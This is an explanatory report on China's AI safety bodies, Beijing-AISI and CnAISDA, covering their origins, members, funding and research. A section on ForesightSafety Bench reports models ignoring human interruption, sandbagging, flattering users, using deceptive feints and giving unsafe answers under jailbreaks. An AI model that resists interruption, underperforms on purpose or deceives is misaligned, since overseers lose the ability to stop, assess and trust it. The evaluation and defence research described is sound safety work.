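# Beijing-AISI and the China AI Safety and Development Association as career routes

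## How China came to set up AI safety institutes, 2023 to early 2025

In September 2024, bureaus of the Beijing city government set up the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), a research institute under Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing Chinese universities, laboratories and state think tanks, debuted in Paris in February 2025. It represents China in dealings with AI safety institutes abroad.

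Beijing-AISI uses the abbreviation by which the British and American institutes became known, and CnAISDA's backers call it China's version of such an institute. People looking for AI safety work in China could take this to mean that both bodies have many jobs, since the British institute started with £50 million a year and over a hundred full-time staff, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest report in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025). The history of the two Chinese bodies gives some reason to be cautious about expecting the same from them.

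### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body that studies, tests or sets standards for the risks of advanced AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two around the time of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) uses these two as its model and describes their work as technical research, standard-setting, and cooperation at home and abroad.

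The most important part of the research is evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, the British institute planned to test whether a large language model makes it easier for a novice to launch a cyberattack. Both institutes work with the companies that build the models to test for capabilities that could help with biological weapons. They also do their own research, for instance on "safety cases", which are a developer's structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

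Later institutes departed from this pattern. The European Union's AI Office regulates companies and does almost no research, yet it represents the EU at meetings of the institutes. Canada, France and India each spread the task over several existing organisations instead of creating a new agency. China therefore had no fixed template to follow when it came to decide. Elmgren and Guest suspected, in their November 2024 article *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*, that this made the argument inside China harder to settle.

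### One word for safety and security

Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. It appears in the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity and in the names of the AI safety bodies. A speaker who refers to AI *anquan* may be talking about the risk that a system escapes human control, that hackers break into a model, or that a chatbot gives politically unwelcome answers.

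The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, runs a testing platform called FlagEval with a category for "safety and values". According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the tests in that category cover help with cyberattacks and leaks of private data, as well as content that harms the national image or slanders the Communist Party. A "safety evaluation" job at a Chinese institute could therefore involve a good deal of political content testing, so applicants would benefit from asking which tests the team runs.

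Official language also pairs *anquan* with development. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, describes balancing the two as one of Xi Jinping's core messages. China's July 2023 rules for generative AI, which were less restrictive than an earlier draft, called for equal emphasis on both. Policy advisers like to use an older party phrase, which Sheehan translates in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024) as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security."

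CnAISDA's name also pairs safety with development. The English name puts safety first, but the Chinese name translates literally as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Singer and colleagues think the switch may be deliberate, emphasizing safety to the foreign audience and development to the domestic one.

### From the extinction statement to the Third Plenum

In China, concern about extreme risks from AI began among scientists. In a 2021 paper, Gao Wen and his co-authors argued that general AI that improves itself would lead to catastrophe without sufficient countermeasures. Gao headed a large state laboratory and is the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. It was unclear at the time whether anyone in government shared the concern.

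On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) reported more than 370 signatories. Only three were from China: Zeng Yi and two Tsinghua University researchers, Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan. But Sheehan points out that senior academics in China often have more influence on policy than their American peers, because they make up the government's advisory bodies. Zeng, for example, sits on a national committee for AI governance.

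That October, Zhang and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The meeting took place at Ditchley Park in England, just before the Bletchley summit, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

China sent a vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, to Bletchley and signed the summit's declaration with twenty-eight other parties, including the United States and the European Union. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sheehan is wary of reading much into the signature. Chinese officials had often said they worried about being excluded from international rule-making, and signing let China stay involved without taking on new requirements.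 Later statements suggest that Chinese leaders were also concerned about the risks themselves. By October 2024 Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures against loss of human control, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

Chinese scientists and policy scholars in these circles saw the British and American institutes as something to copy, or at least respond to. The first public sign came in June 2024 at BAAI's annual conference, when Max Tegmark, a US-based physicist and AI safety campaigner, raised the subject on a panel. Several of the Chinese panellists said they liked the idea of a Chinese institute. Yao and Zhang explicitly called for one at a conference in July.

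In July 2024 the party leadership took up AI safety at the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee that sets economic and social policy roughly every five years. The official English version of the resolution from the meeting, held on 15–18 July, includes a call to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system", while Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024) has "AI security supervision system". The translations differ because *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". The official choice of "safety" may be significant. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review by a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, notes that translations of some earlier party texts had used "security".

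Sheehan reads the clause's position as a sign that the party leadership had large-scale threats to the public in mind. It appears in a subsection on public security, after disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while the resolution deals with AI-generated content elsewhere. The commentaries that followed are less clear. An official explainer mentioned employment, privacy and "the norms of international relations". An article in the *People's Daily* by a Jiangsu provincial official called for research on "frontier safety technology". In August the head of China's internet regulator, Zhuang Rongwen, discussed the resolution in an interview. According to the summary in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*, his examples of misuse were leaked personal information, fake information and breaches of intellectual property. Catastrophic risk is one of several concerns in these texts,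 and the clause is about a supervision system rather than an institute. Still, people who wanted an institute could now cite a party resolution in support.

### The contest for national standing

Several groups were already bidding to become China's AI safety institute. On 19 June 2024 Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" on X, calling it "complementary" to other countries' safety institutes. Elmgren and Guest doubted that the network had much substance, because its website was only in English and the homepage merely linked to work its members had already done.

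Shanghai followed on 8 July with the Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory, a partnership between a municipal centre for information security testing and a research centre of Shanghai AI Lab, the city's large government-backed AI laboratory. Beijing-AISI was set up on 3 September, with Zeng as its head. That day Zeng told a seminar in Beijing that AI safety governance is not a matter of countries competing for international influence, according to China Daily's *Zeng Yi* (2024). Elmgren and Guest saw competition within China, describing the two new bodies as "not-so-subtly vying for a promotion to the national level". They cited Beijing-AISI's choice of abbreviation and the meeting it hosted with the British institute that October.

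Later in September, Zeng spoke at the United Nations and showed a slide with another name, the "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", as a rough equivalent of an AISI. This is the literal translation of CnAISDA's Chinese name. The slide suggests that the plan for a national network, or at least its name, existed about five months before the Paris launch. DigiChina also found a website with the same Chinese name, first archived that month, which listed no people or organisations behind it.

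While these groups competed for the title, older institutions were doing most of an AISI's work. Elmgren and Guest set out to identify them in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They reviewed English-language reporting on Chinese AI governance and searched the Chinese web and Chinese government sites for terms such as "AI safety" combined with "testing" or "standards". An institution qualified if it performed at least one core function of an AISI and had close links to the government. They judged five to be the most promising partners for foreign institutes.

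| Institution | What it is | Recommended topic | Example of relevant work |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Evaluations | Fangsheng, a test platform that covers bias, violent content and "public order and morality" |
| Shanghai AI Lab | Government-backed research laboratory | Technical research, evaluations, international cooperation | SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that includes help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons |
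| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Standards | A voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024 |
| Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) | Policy institute at Tsinghua University under Xue Lan | International cooperation | A yearly forum for Chinese and foreign experts |
| BAAI | Government-backed research institute | International cooperation | Co-host of the Beijing round of the International Dialogues on AI Safety |

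The study put Beijing-AISI, the Shanghai laboratory and Zeng's network in a separate group of newcomers with little activity so far. The Beijing institute was only a few weeks old at the time, so its lack of activity meant little. It is more significant for the Shanghai laboratory, where Concordia AI, looking back in early 2025, found no news of any activity since its founding.

### Outside the International Network

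At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments signed a statement aiming to link their AI safety institutes. Chinese representatives attended but did not sign. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member, although individual Chinese experts joined some sessions.

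DigiChina concludes that China was not invited at least partly because it had no institute. That is hard to reconcile with Elmgren and Guest's account, in which Kenya and Australia had no institute either but were still invited. Kenya had not even signed the Seoul statement. An institute would have given China a stronger claim to a place, but the hosts were evidently willing to invite a country without one when they wanted it to attend.

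Only outsiders have offered explanations for why China took so long. DigiChina reports that observers "privately speculated" about the delay and calls the back story unclear.

Rivalry between institutions has the most evidence behind it, because the bids from Beijing and Shanghai were public. Sheehan adds that several parts of the Chinese state were competing to lead on AI governance, and that a new body needs wide agreement among them. Elmgren and Guest suspected similar manoeuvring within the party-state over a national institute's location, staff and goals, but said they were guessing.

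They also supposed that China, which had ambitions to lead in AI governance, did not want to be seen following a British and American trend. Japan had transliterated the English words "AI Safety Institute" for its own body's official name, and Beijing would presumably have found doing the same embarrassing. This is plausible, but it rests on an inference about what officials felt.

The remaining suggested reason for the delay is that Beijing feared it would set up a Western-style institute and Washington would then keep it out of the network. That fear would have had some basis, since some American officials had reportedly opposed China's presence at Bletchley. But the worry about exclusion that Sheehan describes could equally have been a reason to hurry, and China eventually presented a national body without any assurance of membership.

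That body's structure as a coalition also supports the first explanation. It meant the government did not have to choose among institutions with overlapping claims, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (October 2025). When CnAISDA's website appeared shortly before the Paris summit, its list of members included Shanghai AI Lab and Zeng's institute at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but not Beijing-AISI or the other Shanghai laboratory.

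## The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance since 2024

Beijing-AISI remains a city-level institute. Nearly everyone who wrote its main piece of research also belongs to another laboratory under Zeng Yi, so it is hard to distinguish the institute from Zeng's other groups.

### Founding, legal form and money

Beijing-AISI is a city institute, but it has been linked to CAICT, a national ministry's think tank, since its founding in September 2024. According to Concordia AI, Zeng's deputy, Wei Kai, also directs CAICT's AI research institute.

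The Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the institute. According to Liu Chao Lab, a psychology laboratory at Beijing Normal University that works with Zeng, the institute is a "new type of research and development institution". China's science ministry defined this category in 2019 as independent legal entities with several kinds of investor, market-style management and flexible hiring. They can register as public institutions, companies or non-profits, so a city can start one without creating the permanent posts of a traditional state institute. Beijing-AISI's registration type, budget, headcount and employment terms are not public.

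The acknowledgements in the institute's largest paper give some idea of its funding. The supervising bureau paid through a project called the "Large Language Model Safety Evaluation and Defense Service Platform". The city's science and technology commission and CASIA, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, also contributed grants. This is project money, mostly from the city, though the institute may also have a core budget.

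The institute's research partners are the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University, Tsinghua University, Beijing Normal University and CAICT. Liu Chao Lab writes that the institute "invited core research teams" from these partners, which suggests that many collaborators keep their jobs elsewhere. The institute also partners with six companies: Zhongke Wenge, RealAI, Trusfort, Ascend Innovation, Smartcloud Testing and Jingxi Zhigu. Tsinghua professor Zhu Jun co-founded RealAI, an AI security startup.

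### Zeng Yi's work and views

Zeng came to AI safety from brain-inspired AI, which uses findings about biological brains to design artificial systems. BrainCog's *Yi Zeng*, a page from Zeng's laboratory, lists Zeng as director of the Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab and founding director of a research centre for AI ethics and governance, both at CASIA. Zeng helped draft the Beijing AI Principles, ethical guidelines that BAAI and several partners published in 2019.

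Besides the seat on the national AI governance committee, Zeng has one on the AI subcommittee of the national science ethics committee, according to *Professor Yi Zeng*, a profile by RAI UK, a British research programme on responsible AI. Zeng was also one of the 39 experts on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, whose final report was *Governing AI for Humanity*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Zeng as an author.

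Ten days after the institute's founding, Zeng set out a programme for this kind of work in a speech, *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (Zeng, 2024). Zeng's main complaint was that developers and regulators mostly react to risks they already know about. Zeng wanted research into the mechanisms inside models that produce the risks, so that safety could be designed in. For this, China would need a connected network of laboratories, research institutes and evaluation centres. Internationally, Zeng called for a framework with the United Nations as "the main channel", and for joint planning against "potential catastrophic or existential risks".

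The Chinese government shares this preference for the UN, but Zeng, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, is much more concerned about existential risk than some official bodies are. CAICT, where Zeng's deputy works, published a long report on AI safety in November 2025. According to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*, CAICT accepted that loss of control over very advanced AI would be extremely severe, but gave it "medium-low priority" because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Zeng's personal views may therefore have shaped much of Beijing-AISI's research agenda.

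### One group under several names

The Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment is the organization most closely related to the institute, and Zeng also directs it. "Superalignment" means keeping AI systems that are more capable than people in line with human intentions. CASIA leads the laboratory, with Peking University and Beijing Normal University as co-founders. It has over 50 researchers in fields from AI to brain science and ethics, according to Liu Chao Lab's *Laboratory Profile*. That number is sometimes the closest available figure to a headcount for Zeng's safety work, but it covers the laboratory rather than the institute and includes university staff. One example is the laboratory's deputy director, the psychologist Liu Chao, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

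The city presented the laboratory in March 2025 at the Zhongguancun Forum, an annual technology conference, as part of a "Collaborative Innovation Matrix" with six other municipal laboratories. Its aims are close to those in Zeng's speech. It seeks to combine external supervision of a model with alignment through the model's internal mechanisms.

Zeng also founded the Center for Long-term AI, which is listed alongside the institute on research papers. ForesightSafety Bench, the institute's main evaluation project, shows how much these groups overlap. Of its 21 authors, 20 list Beijing-AISI as an affiliation, 18 list the BrainCog laboratory at CASIA, and one lists only Beijing-AISI.

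The arrangement may be changing. In November 2025, a World Internet Conference report listed Zeng under the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Beijing-AISI. Its successor, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), appears to list Zeng under Beijing-AISI and Renmin University's Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence, but not the Academy. If Zeng has moved, the institute's ties to CASIA could weaken, and Renmin could become a more important partner.

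### ForesightSafety Bench

In February 2026 the group released a large set of safety tests for language models. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety Bench*, argue that existing tests concentrate on known harms and pay too little attention to risks that have yet to appear. The name echoes *qianzhan* (前瞻), "forward-looking", a word in the institute's Chinese name that the usual English version omits. (Some English pages keep it and write "Beijing Prospective Institute for AI Safety and Governance". It is the same body.)

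The benchmark divides risk into 94 categories on three levels:

- **Fundamental safety** has 35 categories. Thirty concern harmful content, such as privacy violations, help with crime, hate and misinformation. The other five concern models that act as agents, for example whether a model stops when a person interrupts it.
- **Extended safety** also has 35, spread evenly over robots, scientific research, social behaviour such as deception, the environment, and catastrophic and existential risks.
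- **Industrial safety** has 24, three for each of eight sectors, including finance, health care and law.

The catastrophic categories include self-replication, power-seeking and help with weapons of mass destruction, so much of the work resembles the British institute's. The misinformation tests also cover "historical or political distortion", so the broad sense of *anquan* is present here too, although it is a small part of the whole.

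The researchers obtained their test questions in three ways. For newer risks, they wrote example cases, had a language model produce variations, and checked the results by hand. For well-studied harms, they sorted and reused questions from earlier benchmarks. They also adapted ordinary knowledge tests. To measure sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, they added a line to multiple-choice questions in which the user claims to believe a wrong answer. To measure sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, they told the model that the user was on a free plan and should get weaker answers to encourage an upgrade. They compared the results with the model's performance on the unaltered questions.

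For most other risk categories, a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, judged whether each response was unsafe, following instructions specific to that category. The score is the percentage of unsafe responses, so lower is better. In several categories, the researchers also repeated the questions with five jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from a public collection.

They tested 22 models from American and Chinese developers, including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen. The results for six of them show how much a model's standing depends on the category.

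| Model | Harmful content | Harmful content, with jailbreaks | Ignoring interruption | Robot tasks | Social behaviour | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5 | 69.4 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | no score | no score | 100 | 9.0 | 40.6 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 33.1 | 82 | 12.7 | 64.4 | 63.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 33 | 58.7 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
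| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7 | 45.3 | 100 | 65.5 | 60.7 | 36.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 17 | 68.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 |

*Percentage of unsafe responses, from Tong and colleagues.*

Developers have largely dealt with plain requests for harmful content. Of the 18 models scored on these requests, 17 gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time. Jailbreaks raised the rate above 30% for three models and hardly affected the newer Claude models. The rates were much higher in the newer categories. Every model used feints, meaning deceptive moves to distract an opponent, in at least 75% of the cases that tested for them.

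The Claude models rank first overall, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had the worst score of all 22 models on robot tasks, where GPT-5.2 had the best. GPT-5.2 failed every test of whether it would stop when interrupted. A model's overall rank is therefore weak evidence of whether it is safe for a particular use.

Some of the numbers are also less reliable than they look. The group's own social-behaviour set has only 140 cases, 20 in each of seven categories, so one answer moves a category's score by five percentage points. The catastrophic-risk tests use written scenarios and written answers. Three models scored 100% on self-replication because GPT-4o judged all their answers unsafe, not because anyone observed them copying themselves. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested. Its own poor score of 61.2% for catastrophic risks shows no obvious bias in its own favour, but the results still depend heavily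 on one model's judgement.

Without any jailbreak, the models gave unsafe answers to roughly a quarter of the science questions, and to more than half of those on pharmacy. Puzzlingly, nine of the 13 models gave safer answers with jailbreaks. Tong and colleagues infer that ordinary scientific questions can work as accidental jailbreaks. But the judge may also have marked legitimate answers about drugs as unsafe, and the well-known jailbreak texts may have made models more likely to refuse. If the jailbreak texts did have that effect, the jailbreak scores understate what a skilled attacker could do.

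One agent category, on whether people can supervise a model's work, relies on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Most models have "violation rates" above 70% in this category. Tong and colleagues define the rate as the share of unsafe instructions that a model carried out, but GPQA contains no unsafe instructions, so it is unclear what these figures mean. In the interruption column, nearly every model has a whole-number percentage, but two have 0.11 and 0.09, which are probably fractions that should read 11% and 9%.

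The paper's boldest conclusion is that training a model for stronger reasoning can make it less safe. This rests on a comparison of DeepSeek-V3.2 with Speciale, a version that DeepSeek optimised for long reasoning. Speciale did far worse on harmful content and on interruption, but clearly better on catastrophic risks, with 10% against 83% for self-replication. Mixed results from one pair of models are weak evidence for a general rule.

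The benchmark is still serious work for an institute less than two years old. The group published it openly, so outsiders can repeat the tests on newer models. It also gives people interested in evaluations the best available picture of the daily work of writing scenarios, checking machine-made questions, and designing instructions for a judge model.

Developers do not appear to have any duty to act on the results. China's compulsory testing runs through the internet regulator. Concordia AI explains that before releasing a public chatbot, a company must register it, submit a safety assessment and give the regulator access to the model. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had registered. Beijing-AISI does not mention any role in this process when it describes its work. The bureau's grant for a "service platform" suggests that the city wants to offer testing to companies, which would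 presumably be voluntary.

### Research on defences

The group also works on making models resist harmful requests. Its paper *Jailbreak Antidote* appeared on 3 October 2024, a month after the institute's founding, so the researchers must have begun it before they had the new affiliation. ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, accepted it for 2025.

The method works while the model is running. A language model represents a request internally as a long series of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers relate to whether the model will refuse. According to Beijing-AISI, the method adjusts about 5% of these internal states. An operator can increase the adjustment for more caution or reduce it for more helpfulness, without retraining the model or slowing it down. The researchers tested the method on nine models against ten kinds of jailbreak, compared it with six other defences, and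 report large gains in safety with little loss on harmless tasks. Zeng's speech called for this sort of work on internal mechanisms. It requires different skills from the benchmark, chiefly the ability to read and alter what happens inside a model.

The same researchers also look for weaknesses. One of their papers shows that safeguards can fail when a model is handling a demanding side task. Another, *StressPrompt*, draws on psychology and found that language models perform best under prompts that would cause moderate stress in a person, much as people perform best under moderate stress.

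### Contacts abroad

Beijing-AISI made foreign contacts almost at once, starting when it met the British institute in October 2024. CnAISDA has since taken the national role, and Zeng is one of its experts. Beijing-AISI's own international work has been mainly on reports and scholarly networks, and most of it involves one foreign partner, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2025. China's internet regulator organises the conference. Contributors came from Alibaba, Tencent, MiniMax, CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab, and from universities in Britain, Germany, Russia and Brazil. Zeng and four others from Beijing-AISI and its sister laboratories were in the writing group. Two of the four, Lu Enmeng and Fan Jinyu, also co-wrote ForesightSafety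 Bench, so at least some staff do both policy and technical work.

The report warns that advanced AI could threaten "even human survival" and proposes a system of safeguards centred on the United Nations. Countries would agree on which risks are intolerable, jointly restrict some uses of AI related to weapons, and share evaluation tools to warn one another early. Agreed emergency procedures could suspend dangerous experiments or halt a model's deployment. The report also criticises export controls as a "zero-sum game mindset", a familiar Chinese government position.

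AI Safety in China considered the report much stronger on extreme risks than the conference's earlier publications, and thought it could influence the regulator. But official summaries of the main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. Interest in AI safety seems to come more from the experts than from political leaders. It has at least lasted, as Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also led the 2026 report, whose contributors include Baidu, Ant Group and the British Standards Institution.

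In the same month as the first report, the two launched the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net). It belongs to an alliance of scientific organisations from countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas investment. AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) names 30 expert members besides the chairs. Eight have foreign affiliations, among them Renan Araujo of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the think tank that produced *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Most of the rest work at Chinese universities, and several also contributed to the 2025 conference report.

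AIR Net plans regular meetings and joint scientific reports. In its very general founding statement, the network asks researchers to take a long-term view, warn of ethical risks, advise policymakers and listen to the public, but it announces no funding, staff or specific projects. For now, the network is useful mainly as a list of people willing to work with Zeng's group, including some whom a foreign researcher could approach without going through Beijing.

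## The China AI Safety and Development Association since 2025

CnAISDA has the national standing that Beijing-AISI lacks, but it has no visible staff or budget of its own. Eight institutions founded it, and their people do the work that appears under its name.

### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. The organisers were Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), which Xue Lan leads, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, led by Andrew Yao. More than 60 experts took part, according to I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Xue chaired the event and presented CnAISDA as China's AISI.

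CnAISDA's own members date its official launch to February 2025. Some accounts give 2024 or June 2025 instead. The 2024 date probably comes from Zeng Yi's slide and the anonymous website that used CnAISDA's name in September 2024. June 2025 is when Singer and colleagues published the first detailed study of CnAISDA.

At the event, CnAISDA shared a document with six proposals:

1. Build a global framework with the United Nations at its centre, in which AI safety institutes discuss common risks and share best practices. Countries should keep abreast of the most advanced systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading.
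2. Cooperate against misuse, including disinformation and the use of AI by terrorists and organised crime.
3. Reach scientific agreement on risks and red lines, and set early warning thresholds for systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans".
4. Share information on safety standards, regulation and technology among research institutions, companies and governments.
5. Set up international research networks on technical safeguards, and expert panels to identify and assess global risks.
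6. Help developing countries with infrastructure, safety testing and policy.

The third proposal is close to the original concern of the British and American institutes. Singer and colleagues point out that France and India had announced their own counterparts that January without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. The Chinese text is less exact than the English, since it calls for early warnings about such systems but does not mention thresholds. Neither version specifies who would issue the warnings or what should happen next.

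The first proposal combines China's usual preference for the UN with a role for the safety institutes. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, was one of the foreign speakers in Paris and gave a reason for having both. He argued that the UN is limited in what it can do about extreme risks such as loss of control, because managing them depends on coordination among the few countries with the most advanced technology.

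### Members and leading figures

The eight founders fall into three groups, as set out in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and CASIA.
- **State-backed laboratories:** BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Government think tanks:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

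In July 2026 the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University listed the same eight in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026).

Beijing-AISI is not among them, but at least two of its leaders are in CnAISDA's network. The association's website presents Zeng Yi as an expert from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose Institute of Automation is a member. It also features Wei Kai of CAICT, who is Zeng's deputy at Beijing-AISI.

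CCID is the member that most surprised Singer and colleagues, since it had little connection to AI safety. It does research for the government, supports more than twenty industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and offers testing services to the military industry. They suggest it might provide administrative support for CnAISDA or be there to represent industrial development alongside the safety researchers.

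Three people at Tsinghua have been the most prominent in CnAISDA:

Turing Award winner **Andrew Yao** heads Tsinghua's College of AI and its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences. The institute's undergraduate programme has produced founders of leading Chinese AI companies. Yao is unusually blunt about the risks of AI. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

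**Xue Lan** advises the State Council, China's cabinet, and chaired the committee whose 2021 ethical norms called for AI to remain under human control. Xue also co-wrote a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme AI risks with Yao and many foreign scientists. Besides I-AIIG, Xue leads the Schwarzman Scholars, a master's programme at Tsinghua where about 80 percent of students come from outside China.

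**Fu Ying** is a former vice minister of foreign affairs who leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks on AI with American think tanks. CnAISDA's website did not mention her in mid-2025, but she presented the new body at another event in Paris and in the *South China Morning Post*. In her article, she also defended open-source AI, in which Chinese companies are strong, against Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing powerful models openly could be catastrophic. She accepted that open models are easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency makes problems easier to find.

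Tsinghua is CnAISDA's hub in practice, and the association's address and telephone number are there. The university also has the right mix of people for the work, with computer scientists, policy advisers and a former diplomat who already knew many of their foreign counterparts. Singer and colleagues thought these people could form part of a secretariat if CnAISDA ever set one up.

### A network without its own staff

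An agency such as the British institute can hire researchers, make testing agreements with AI companies and publish results in its own name. CnAISDA's members keep their separate staff, budgets and research programmes. The network gives them a common name and foreign institutes a single point of contact, but if a foreign institute wants to test a model with China, one of the members has to supply the researchers and the computers. Singapore, for example, has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

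Geopolitechs, a newsletter whose writer attended side events in Paris, was sceptical from the beginning. It described CnAISDA as "a loose network without a secretariat or executive body", and doubted that a list of famous institutions would mean much without an agenda, authority and resources. The study by Singer and colleagues supported this view in June 2025. It found that CnAISDA, unlike the British institute, had no separate staff, research teams or budget, and did not appear to have any role in testing models. That October, AI Frontiers still described it as having no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website.

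There is no public sign that this has changed. The website was still online in April 2026, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, consulted it for *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2026 I-AIIG again called CnAISDA a "collaborative network" and a "platform", and did not mention employees or money. It also wrote that CnAISDA would "continue to advance research on frontier AI safety evaluation", which sounds more like the work of an ordinary AISI, but the evaluation research it described came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. CnAISDA could have a few unannounced administrators, but a research staff of any size would be much harder to overlook.

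### The link to government

At first, only people connected with CnAISDA said it had official backing. I-AIIG said the member institutions had founded it "under the support of the Chinese government", and Fu wrote much the same in the *South China Morning Post*. Neither named a ministry. Concordia AI noted at the time that no government representative had publicly endorsed CnAISDA, though state media covered the launch extensively.

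In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation policy at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said at a conference that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* calls this the first public confirmation from an official. His statement is good evidence of government approval, but he did not explain what the support consisted of.

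The choice of speaker was informative because Singer and colleagues had already guessed that the NDRC was the department behind CnAISDA. The best evidence came a year later in Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, written after the May 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Sheehan and others had heard that CnAISDA is "under the NDRC", although it is not formally part of the government. Sheehan does not name the sources. This link would fit the NDRC's wider role, since the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across ministries after the release of ChatGPT. The NDRC also issued an international plan in July 2026 that includes cooperation on AI safety governance, according to Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026).

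Two of CnAISDA's members, CAICT and CCID, belong to a ministry, and the state funds or supervises the others. These ties give CnAISDA several ways to reach officials but no authority over anyone. No published law, regulation or charter sets out what CnAISDA must do, which body it reports to or what it may require of AI companies. The internet regulator remains responsible for compulsory testing. TC260, the standards committee that works under that regulator, has a new working group on AI safety, which Sheehan expects to become important in how China deals with frontier risks. Domestic rules on catastrophic risk are therefore more likely to come from that group than from CnAISDA.

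### The 2025 plenary and the company commitments

Huo was speaking at China's main AI event, the World AI Conference in Shanghai, on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA had organised a three-hour plenary there on "development and safety". It was CnAISDA's first major public activity since Paris and the conference's first plenary to focus on safety. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yao. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The warning was notable because CAICT writes standards and tests models for the government.

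The most concrete result was a new version of Chinese AI companies' voluntary safety commitments. The China AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT, had published the original *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024. The 17 signatories included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax, Ant and Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business). They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their systems, and research frontier safety.

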